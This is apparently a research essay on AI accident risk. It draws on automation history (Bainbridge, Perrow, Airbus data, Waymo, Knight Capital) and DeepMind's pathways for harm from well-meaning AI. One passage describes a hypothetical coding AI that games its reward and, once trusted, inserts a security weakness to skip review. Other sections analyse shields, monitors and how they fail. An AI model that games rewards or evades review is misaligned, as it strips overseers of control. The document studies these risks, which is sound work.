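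Becker and colleagues spread the test cases through the work instead. Participants looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 32 people found 68.0% of the real targets without test cases and 75.6% with them, so they missed about a quarter fewer. False alarms didn't rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the test cases. They didn't inspect more letters when no target was present.

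This explains why planted errors may not help people notice other types of error. In another experiment, people who saw test cases with only one of the two targets got no better at finding the other. A hospital that plants wrong doses may therefore help pharmacists notice wrong doses but not dangerous drug combinations. Planted errors are least likely to help with a type of error that nobody has thought of.

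Many countries require airports to project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Doing the same for AI could take a lot of extra work. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 decisions, its owners would have to add about nine planted errors to every 1,000 real decisions to raise the error rate reviewers see to 1%, and about 110 to raise it to 10%. They would also need a reliable way to remove any planted error that a reviewer approved, before it reached a patient or a bank.

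Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some cases are tests, and identifying each one afterwards, should reduce this loss of trust. Planting errors may also be no better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

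### Practising without the system

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't practical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

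Practice on real work leads to more errors if people are less accurate than the system. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 cases and staff make one in 100. If the agent handles all of 100,000 cases, it makes 100 errors. If staff handle 5% of them to stay in practice, the total rises to 145 before any review. That could still be worthwhile if practice prevents a few very serious errors when the agent fails. Staff could also practise on cases where mistakes are easy to fix, with the agent checking their work.

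### Using AI to choose what people review

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but the evidence on shared errors suggests it may miss the same errors as the system it checks. It could be more useful for choosing which cases a person should see. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and an AI checker flags 2,000, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Pharmacists who read only the flagged prescriptions would see a dangerous one 4% of the time, instead of 0.1%. If they missed 20% of those 80, 16 would get through, along with the 20 that the checker didn't flag. The total would be 36, compared with 50 if they had read all 100,000 and missed half of the dangerous ones.

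But nobody would look at the 20 unflagged errors, which might be the ones the two systems share. This is a version of Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails. Pharmacists could read a random sample of unflagged prescriptions, but 1,000 of them would contain only about 0.2 dangerous ones on average, so the pharmacists would take a long time to notice if the checker was getting worse.

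Designers can also make errors easier to spot. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An AI agent that loses access to a patient's allergy records should stop and report it rather than write a polished recommendation without them.

### What would show that oversight loses more than automation gains

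A system that makes fewer errors could still cause more harm per decision if reviewers missed enough of the errors that remained. For example, an old system might make 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, of which reviewers miss 10%, so 20 get through. A new one might make only 50 errors in the same number of decisions, but if reviewers miss half of them, 25 get through. In this example the miss rate rises fivefold when errors fall fourfold, which is a much stronger effect than Wolfe found. If Wolfe's two results lie on a smooth curve, a fourfold fall in errors would raise the miss rate by a factor of only about 1.7.

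A good test would randomly assign teams to the old or new system and run long enough for people to get used to the system they were given. Researchers would record the harm from every uncaught error, since a count alone could miss a shift towards more harmful ones. To distinguish 20 uncaught errors per 10,000 decisions from 25, they would need roughly 140,000 decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. They could measure the miss rate more quickly by planting errors, but planting too many would make reviewers more alert than usual.

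The test should also include periods without the system, to measure lost skill. Suppose staff used to make errors in 5% of cases and make them in 2% with AI, but after a year they make errors in 10% of the cases they have to handle alone. If all errors do equal harm, the AI increases total harm only if it is unavailable for more than 37.5% of cases. If errors in those cases are 100 times as harmful, as they might be when an autopilot disconnects in an emergency, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

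## Whether accidents in automated industries became rarer and more severe

A common claim is that automation replaces many small failures with a few large ones. Air France 447 seems to fit, because the autopilot worked until it disconnected and left an unprepared crew to fly by hand. If AI follows the same pattern, its mistakes could become rarer and still do more harm. Records from aviation, nuclear power, automated trading and self-driving cars are relevant to the claim, though some are much better than others.

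### How the mix of accidents can mislead

Suppose an industry has 90 minor accidents and 10 major ones a year. After automating, it has 10 minor accidents and 5 major ones. Both kinds have become rarer, but the share of accidents that are major has risen from 10% to 33% because minor accidents fell faster. A rise in that share therefore doesn't show that automation made the industry more dangerous.

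An industry that once had 90 minor accidents and 10 major ones might now have 10 minor and 5 major. If a minor accident costs $1,000 and a major one costs $100,000, total harm falls from $1.09 million to $510,000. In a real trade-off between frequency and severity, major accidents would have to become more common or more damaging. If the industry had ended up with 10 minor accidents and 15 major ones, accidents would have fallen by three quarters, but total harm would have risen to $1.51 million.

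*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have, relies on the same arithmetic. A kind of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the overall rate. A fair test of the claim therefore has to measure the frequency, severity and total harm of accidents separately.

### Perrow's theory and the reply to it

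In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known reason to expect large accidents. He thought two features made a system dangerous. One is complexity, meaning parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it.

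At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. It appeared closed to the operators because the control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but together they were very hard to understand in the time available.

Perrow concluded that systems with both features will have some accidents whatever their owners do. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Safety devices can help, but they also add parts that can interact. He also doubted that an organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which complexity requires, and impose the strict central procedures that tight coupling requires.

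Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described how US aircraft carriers combined the two styles. Officers gave orders in routine work, but in urgent situations the people who knew most about the problem took over, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

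This is a good answer to Perrow's point about managers, but a few organisations with clean records can't refute a theory that predicts accidents will be rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow. Neither view implies that automation must make serious accidents more common, since accidents can become rarer even if they can't be eliminated.

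### Airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations, each with more automation than the one before. It counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone, and as a hull loss if the aircraft is beyond economic repair.

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
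|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These are ten-year averages, and those for the two oldest generations come from earlier decades, so part of the improvement must come from better regulation, training and safety culture. Airbus credits these too. The comparison between generations 3 and 4 is fairer because it covers the same ten years, though the airlines that fly them may differ. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

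From generation 3 to generation 4, hull losses fell by 77% and fatal accidents by 71%. Fatal accidents therefore rose slightly relative to hull losses, the same change in mix as in the invented example. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground, fatal accidents fell by about 85%, and the relative rise disappears.

The automation also reduced some of the worst kinds of accident the most. Fatal crashes in which pilots lost control in flight, as on Air France 447, were 91% less common in generation 4 aircraft than in generation 3. Accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway, which people often survive, fell by 60%.

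A single year can look very different from the long-term trend. According to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), the airline association IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, down from 54 the year before, but deaths rose from 244 to 394. Most of the deaths occurred in two crashes, when an Air India Boeing 787 came down after take-off and when a regional jet and a military helicopter collided over the United States. Over longer periods, fatal accidents have become rarer, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA figures quoted by Airways.

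Airbus leaves the 787 crash, which killed 260 people, out of its rates because investigators haven't yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fatal accident rate for generation 4 aircraft by only 0.01 per million flights, even if they had averaged just 10 million flights a year over the decade.

Total harm has fallen as well. Airlines made about 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, yet Airbus reports fewer accidents in each successive decade. Perrow counted aircraft among his complex, tightly coupled systems, so aviation shows that an industry can greatly reduce accidents in such systems, even if it may never eliminate them.

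### Nuclear power

The best support for the claim comes from nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. It estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and focuses on those that cost at least $20 million.

The yearly rate of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986 and then levelled off at about 0.002 to 0.003. With nearly 400 reactors running, that is about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But costs since 1980 follow a Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.55, low enough for the mean to be infinite. Fukushima in 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

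Wheatley and colleagues say it is well known that better control of complex systems tends to suppress small failures but often makes extreme ones more frequent or larger. They ask whether nuclear power is an example. They also suggest that part of the change may have come from the industry reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if nothing at the plants had changed. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that recorded incidents rose from 0.55 a year before Three Mile Island to 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, then fell to just over 2. More reactors must explain some of the rise, but fuller reporting could explain some too.

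Expensive accidents in general don't appear to have become more common. Of the 44 accidents before 1980, 22 cost more than $283 million. The fitted curve implies that only about 14 of the 59 later accidents cost that much, although many more reactors were running. Only the very largest losses grew, and there are few of those to study.

Four accidents released far more radiation than the pattern among smaller ones would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon kings", and think that beyond some point an accident runs out of control. But two of the four, at Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, happened before 1980, so later changes can't have caused them. The evidence for outliers in cost is weaker. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but acknowledges that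 its tests lose power when applied to the 20 most expensive.

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of analysis. They argue that past accidents are of little use for predicting future ones, because every reactor is different and the industry changes its plants after each major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in industries that learn from their losses. They also found almost the same distribution of costs in the 1980s as since 1990, which suggests that the reforms after Chernobyl didn't make extreme losses smaller.

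Even if accidents did become rarer and more severe, automation may not have been the cause. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry also introduced full control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and a separate risk model for each plant. Neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima is a clear case of automation hiding small failures until a large one occurred. At Chernobyl, the operators had switched off safety systems for a test, and at Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators.

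### Automated trading

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September. It begins with a fund company using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

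High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. In the meantime, some shares had sold for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

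Each program did roughly what its owner wanted, but together they caused a crash that no owner intended. This fits Perrow's theory well, and the five-second pause worked by briefly loosening the coupling. However, the crash may not have been entirely accidental. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, and US prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

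Knight Capital's loss in 2012 is a clearer case of a mistake. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. On 1 August, orders sent to that server activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code kept buying and selling because it didn't register that the customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the same fault on those servers.

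These cases show that automation can turn a small error into a very large loss before anyone understands it, but not that large failures have replaced small ones, because nobody publishes a count of trading errors comparable to accidents per million flights. A clerk's typing error that cost a firm $5,000 in 1985 would probably have been recorded only in the firm's own books. It is also not obvious that crashes have become worse. The main US share index fell about 9% at the lowest point of the 2010 crash and soon regained most of the loss. It fell 22.6% in a single day in October 1987, when people still did most of the trading, although computer programs also played a part.

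### Self-driving cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published enough mileage data for others to calculate its crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study based on the company's data, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers.

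*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently supports the general finding. The researchers read the reports of every Waymo crash from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

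Three sets of figures show a larger reduction in serious crashes than in minor ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if automation traded small crashes for large ones. One comes from Teoh and colleagues, and another from a study of insurance claims that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises. The most recent comes from Waymo itself and runs to June 2026.

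| Data | Reduction in less serious events | Reduction in more serious events |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 50 million miles | 68% (all police-reportable crashes) | 81% (crashes with injuries) |
| Insurance claims, 25.3 million miles | 88% (property damage) | 92% (injuries) |
| Waymo's own analysis, over 270 million miles | 82% (crashes with any injury) | 95% (crashes with serious injury or death) |

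Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes and 841 fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes, including about 58 serious ones, while Waymo's cars had about 185, including about 3 serious ones. Serious crashes therefore made up under 2% of injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with nearly 6% for human drivers.

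Some of this has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where there were very few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this is weak evidence about deaths.

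#### When many cars fail together

Crash rates treat each car separately and can miss failures that cars share. Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after one of its cars in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow and hit it, and another Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes later. The damage was minor, but two human drivers would probably not have made the same mistake about one truck. The later recall over stopped school buses also concerned a fault in shared software.

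A larger shared failure happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation rule early on and was now adapting it to its larger fleet.

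Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all because of dark traffic lights, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, workers or emergency crews had to move the car. According to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, and that the company had about 70 remote assistants.

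The cars asked a person before taking a risk, as Shah recommended for an uncertain system. This safeguard worked well for each car, but it put all their requests in the same queue, and asking causes little delay only if someone is free to answer. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer two requests a minute. If the cars send 100 requests a minute, no car waits long. If they send 200, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour 1,800 requests are waiting.

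Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell every car that an area has lost power. This should help in the next power cut, but other emergencies could overload the system differently. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of cars stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

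If Waymo's estimate of 55 fewer serious crashes is right, fleet failures would have to cause roughly 55 serious injuries or deaths to cancel the benefit of safer driving so far. One disaster could conceivably cause that many, for example if stalled cars blocked the main route to a hospital after an earthquake.

### AI agents that repair computer systems

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a 2026 post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, applies the same worry to AI agents. It responds to a proposal that agents should be the first to deal with faults in a company's computer systems and call a person only when they are stuck. The post predicts that agents will fix many faults, but that one day an agent will try to fix a problem too complex for it and make the problem worse.

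People would then join late and have to understand the original fault, everything the agent had changed, and why. They might even have to work against the agent while it kept trying to fix the fault. The post argues that more capable agents will be harder to reason about, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. A reader compares this to Knight Capital, where the attempted repair spread the fault. Another reader expects agents to mask faults, as Bainbridge said automatic controllers can.

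The mechanism is plausible, but the post is a forecast and doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year that cost $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. If agents fix 990 of them at negligible cost and make the other 10 fifty times as expensive, the total falls to $5 million. The agents would increase total harm only if they made the remaining faults more than 100 times as expensive. Knight's loss shows that a single failure can be that expensive, so the company would need to limit what an agent can change before a person checks it.

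### How closely these industries resemble AI agents

| Industry | Frequency | Severity | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Far fewer accidents per flight | No clear long-term rise | Fewer accidents despite many more flights |
| Nuclear power | Fewer accidents per reactor | Typical accident cheaper, largest far more expensive | Mostly from a few disasters |
| Automated trading | Unknown | Some very large, fast losses | Unknown |
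| Self-driving cars | Fewer crashes per mile | Milder crashes, but a new kind of shared failure | Lower for crashes; harm from shared failures unclear |

Only nuclear power fits the whole claim that accidents became both rarer and more severe, and the role of automation there is doubtful. Airliner accidents and ordinary self-driving crashes contradict the claim. Trading supports only the narrower point that automated systems can fail on a large scale very quickly.

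Aviation has the most encouraging record, but airliners differ from AI agents in important ways. An airliner does one job, regulators approve its design before it carries passengers, and investigators publish what they learn from serious crashes. A company may give an AI agent new kinds of work every week and replace the underlying model within months. Developers could copy much of aviation's approach, but aviation's accident rates don't show how AI agents will perform without it.

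A nuclear plant can cause a disaster because of what it contains and who lives nearby. The harm an AI agent can do likewise depends on what it controls. An agent that sorts invoices cannot cause an accident like Fukushima, while one that runs a chemical plant takes on the plant's existing dangers, whatever its error rate.

Trading programs resemble agents that buy goods or change computer systems, because they act quickly, depend on frequent software updates and respond to other programs. But the trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed simple rules, whereas a capable agent might have noticed that it was selling shares for a penny and stopped. Exchanges can also pause a market and cancel obviously mistaken trades, but when an agent deletes a company's records or sends its data to the wrong person, the mistake can rarely be undone.

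Self-driving cars are the closest technological match to AI agents, since they rely on machine learning, run as many copies of the same system and sometimes request human help. A single driving error can hurt only people near the car, but an error by an agent with access to a bank's accounts or a hospital's prescriptions isn't limited in that way. The stalled cars in San Francisco may therefore be a better guide to such agents' failures than the crash statistics.

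## How much accident risk remains once intent is solved

Suppose developers learn to build powerful AI systems that reliably try to do what their operators want, and the operators want nothing terrible. The systems could still be wrong about the world, what people want, or their own abilities. Most of their errors would be ordinary, such as a wrong dose or a deleted database. It is harder to say whether an honest error could do lasting damage to humanity.

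A well-meaning AI system could still cause a serious accident in three fairly plausible ways. It could build a successor that doesn't share its aims, carry out a huge irreversible project based on a wrong model of the world, or fail in many places at once after society has come to depend on it. It might also corrupt people's values, as Dai feared, though that would probably happen more slowly.

### Building a successor with the wrong aims

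In 2018, Shah argued that a well-motivated AI system was unlikely to cause human extinction by mistake, but noted that it could still do so by building an unaligned successor. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate much of AI research, and they expect developers to need AI's help with safety work if progress becomes very fast. An aligned system might therefore design the training for its successor without being reckless, because its operators asked it to.

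This ends in disaster only if the training gives the successor the wrong aims, the tests miss the problem, and somebody gives the successor enough power to do serious harm.

Shah and colleagues describe how training could go wrong for a system that writes code and is rewarded for how many of its changes are put into use. The developers want good code, but the system learns the goal of getting its changes accepted. As long as reviewers check its work carefully, the two goals lead to similar behaviour. Once the developers trust the system, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It can then add a security weakness that lets it skip review. An AI that designed this training in good faith could choose the same flawed reward that a human might.

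An aligned AI system could, through an honest mistake, build a successor that knowingly acts against its developers' intent. The successor's behaviour would count as misalignment, but its cause would be the first system's mistake.

Whether solving intent removes this risk depends on how general the solution is. If people have a general method for giving any system the right aims, an aligned builder would want to use it on the successor too. If their method worked only because they could check one particular system's answers, it might fail on a more capable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable.

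The risk also adds up over generations. If each new system has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is nearly 10%. But if each aligned system is better than the last at aligning its successor, so that the chance of failure halves each generation, the total stays below 2% no matter how many generations follow. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether skill at aligning new systems grows faster than the difficulty of aligning them.

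An AI that builds its successor may be in the best position to notice a problem in it, since the builder has the training records and may be nearly as capable. Human researchers could run their own tests but might struggle to judge a system that outperforms them. A copy of the builder could share its blind spots, so a separately developed reviewer would probably be more useful.

If everyone misses the problem at first, the damage depends on how much the successor controls before somebody finds it. Developers could restrict its access, have the older system monitor it, and keep the older system ready to take over. These precautions work less well if development is very fast. If a new generation arrives every week and a problem takes a month to show, about four more generations may have inherited it by then.

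### A huge project based on a wrong model

The DeepMind plan for preventing misalignment relies on overseers knowing everything the AI knows about its own outputs. Shah and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with a side effect the AI doesn't know about. Their example is a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If the overseers asked about side effects, the system could answer honestly and still leave out the most important one because it didn't know about it.

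Several governments might ask an aligned system to slow global warming by spreading an engineered alga across an ocean to absorb carbon. As with Castle Bravo, every calculation in the system's model could be correct, but the model could leave out something important, in this case that the alga will starve the plankton that young fish eat. This would become a disaster only if the reviewers also missed the omission, the alga spread widely before fish stocks fell, and there was no practical way to remove it.

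A project of this size would probably involve many agents, which makes gaps easier to miss. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent combining other agents' work may not know how those agents produced it. They compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which senior managers didn't take concerns from lower down seriously enough. In the ocean project, one agent might note that its plankton data came from a single summer, while the agent writing the final plan sees only the first agent's conclusion.

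On the other hand, many people could notice that something was wrong. Marine biologists could compare the system's forecasts with their own measurements, and fishing crews would see their catches fall. A careful system would also keep checking its predictions and treat a large surprise as a reason to stop. But stopping would achieve little if the alga could keep spreading by itself.

Engineers can sometimes make a project like this reversible. For example, they could design the alga to need a nutrient that the sea doesn't contain, so that it would die out if ships stopped supplying it. This would cost more, and the alga might evolve to do without the nutrient, but it would give people a good chance of undoing a mistake. A well-meaning system should usually prefer this version, but it might not if its operators were in a great hurry or if it was wrongly certain that its model was complete.

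### Failure in many places at once

The third pathway requires only ordinary decisions. Hospitals, banks, power companies and delivery firms could each adopt AI because it works better than what they had, and over the years they would let go of staff and older equipment they no longer seemed to need. Then an event might trigger a flaw that many of their AI systems share, and they would have nothing to fall back on.

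Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts. One thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI systems supported national infrastructure or defence with no fallback. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what was wrong.

People would quickly notice a sudden failure, but to prevent it they would have to notice the shared dependence beforehand, and a single hospital can't easily tell how many others rely on the same model. Developers and cloud companies can see more of this dependence. But the experts in the survey rated companies that provide computing power and data among the least vulnerable to AI risks, so these companies may have less reason to act. A gradual failure would be harder to spot. If one model slightly underestimated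 the risk of certain loans at every bank, each bank's results might look normal next to its competitors'.

The damage from a sudden failure depends largely on whether it outlasts society's reserves. Suppose AI agents schedule all deliveries to a city with three days' supply of food. A one-day failure would be a nuisance, but a ten-day failure would leave the city without food for a week. If people could make a third of the usual deliveries by hand and ration food to half the normal amount, the supply would last 18 days. A fairly crude backup could therefore prevent most of the harm.

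This pathway could kill a great many people, but it seems the least likely of the three to cause human extinction, because survivors could usually repair the systems or rebuild without them. Military systems may be an exception, since a flaw shared by several countries' early-warning systems could start a war that nobody intended.

### DeepMind's four safeguards

Shah and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce the risk of severe harm from mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" to check their actions, and deploying them in stages. They give examples but don't test how much each safeguard helps, and the recent evidence is mostly indirect.

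Greater capability directly addresses the cause of mistakes, which is a lack of ability or information. Competition helps too, because customers will pay for a system that gets more things right. But tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that greater capability can prevent many errors without making a system much better at recognising the errors it still makes. Greater capability is also an awkward remedy for the successor problem, because trying to build a more capable system creates the risk.

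Avoiding extreme stakes means keeping AI out of situations where a few actions could do enormous harm. Shah and colleagues think such situations are rare enough that people could simply ban AI from them. They note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a ban works only if people can recognise the danger beforehand. It wouldn't cover a laboratory that discovered a dangerous technology by accident, or the use of AI across a thousand hospitals where the stakes at each one seemed modest.

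Such a ban would also be hard to maintain during a war. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. That is a very rough guess, and most of those casualties were presumably intended, but it illustrates how readily armies use AI when they think it gives them an advantage. An army that expects to lose without AI is unlikely to give it up to avoid accidents.

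#### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action an AI system proposes and allows only safe ones to go ahead. Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 system for cooling data centres that used a shield to keep the centres within safe operating limits. Shields work well there because engineers can specify limits such as a maximum temperature, but it's much harder to write a rule that separates a good business contract from a ruinous one.

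Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* extends the idea to agents that use many tools. It recommends automated checks before and during each action, and across several steps, that can stop the agent or call a person. The checks should be stricter when the stakes are high, when people can't undo the action, or when the agent has a long memory and can choose its own tools. Transferring money would therefore need more checking than drafting a website.

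Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a shield catches 9 of those but also flags 1% of the safe actions. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, and only about 1 in 1,100 would be real. If it flagged just 0.01% of the safe actions, it would raise about 110 alarms a day, about 1 in 12 would be real, and people could reasonably investigate them all. A company under pressure might make the shield less sensitive to reduce alarms, which would let more harmful actions through.

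People can also rely on a barrier that isn't working, as Anthropic did when a misconfiguration left its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. And no shield can reject the ocean project for a reason that neither its designers nor the AI has thought of.

#### Staged deployment

With staged deployment, developers test a system in many settings, fix the problems they find, and gradually move to settings where more is at stake. Shah and colleagues cite self-driving cars as the model. Waymo's crash record suggests this can work very well for individual cars. But a small fleet couldn't have revealed the backlog of requests that built up during the San Francisco power cut, so developers also need to simulate emergencies at the scale they are about to reach.

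This safeguard is probably the most vulnerable to competition, because each stage takes time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts the methodical testing needed to prevent accidents with the "move fast and break things" culture of consumer software, where failures are usually only inconvenient. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down bears the whole burden of doing so, even though everyone benefits.

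Urgency can weaken staged deployment even without a rival. During an epidemic, a three-month trial of an AI-designed vaccine might lead to more deaths than it prevents. Going faster could then be the right decision, but it would still raise the chance of an undetected error.

### Published estimates

Estimates of how much accident risk would remain once intent is solved are hard to find. The closest figures come from Saeri and colleagues, who asked about misalignment separately from "lack of capability or robustness", which means failing to perform reliably under varying conditions.

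The experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

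Assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts gave misalignment an average 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their average for lack of capability or robustness must be between about 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks were at 5% or more and it wasn't among the five above 10%. A catastrophe from lack of capability or robustness would therefore be anywhere from about half as likely as one from misalignment to slightly more likely.

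This isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's view that severe harm is much less likely from mistakes than from misalignment, though the two seem to conflict. A $100 billion loss would be terrible but wouldn't significantly harm humanity as a whole. The survey also didn't ask experts to assume that intent was solved, so some may have been thinking of unreliable systems that were both incapable and misaligned. And the categories overlap, since "dangerous capabilities", which the experts put at 12%, includes harm from misuse, misalignment and system failures.

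The percentages may also be too high. The experts had studied AI risks but didn't necessarily have good forecasting records, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 of only 0.01% to 0.35%, though with much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

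In his discussion with Kosoy, Shah imagined her objecting that solving intent alignment might reduce the risk from 10% to 3%, whereas her own research could reduce it from 10% to 1%. These numbers are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence about the size of the risk, but they illustrate how solving intent could remove most of the risk and still leave a lot of work to do.

### An illustrative calculation

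Without a good estimate, it's still possible to see what the answer depends on. A simple model multiplies three quantities:

**risk ≈ irreversible decisions × chance of an undetected error per decision × chance that the error is catastrophic**

Suppose AI systems make 100 irreversible decisions. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error that nobody catches in time, and 1% of such errors are catastrophic. The total risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 decisions, a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error in each, and a 10% chance that the error is catastrophic, the total risk is about 10%. These inputs are invented, but neither set is obviously absurd.

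| Case | Irreversible decisions | Chance of undetected error | Chance that the error is catastrophic | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| More decisions | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| More undetected errors | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
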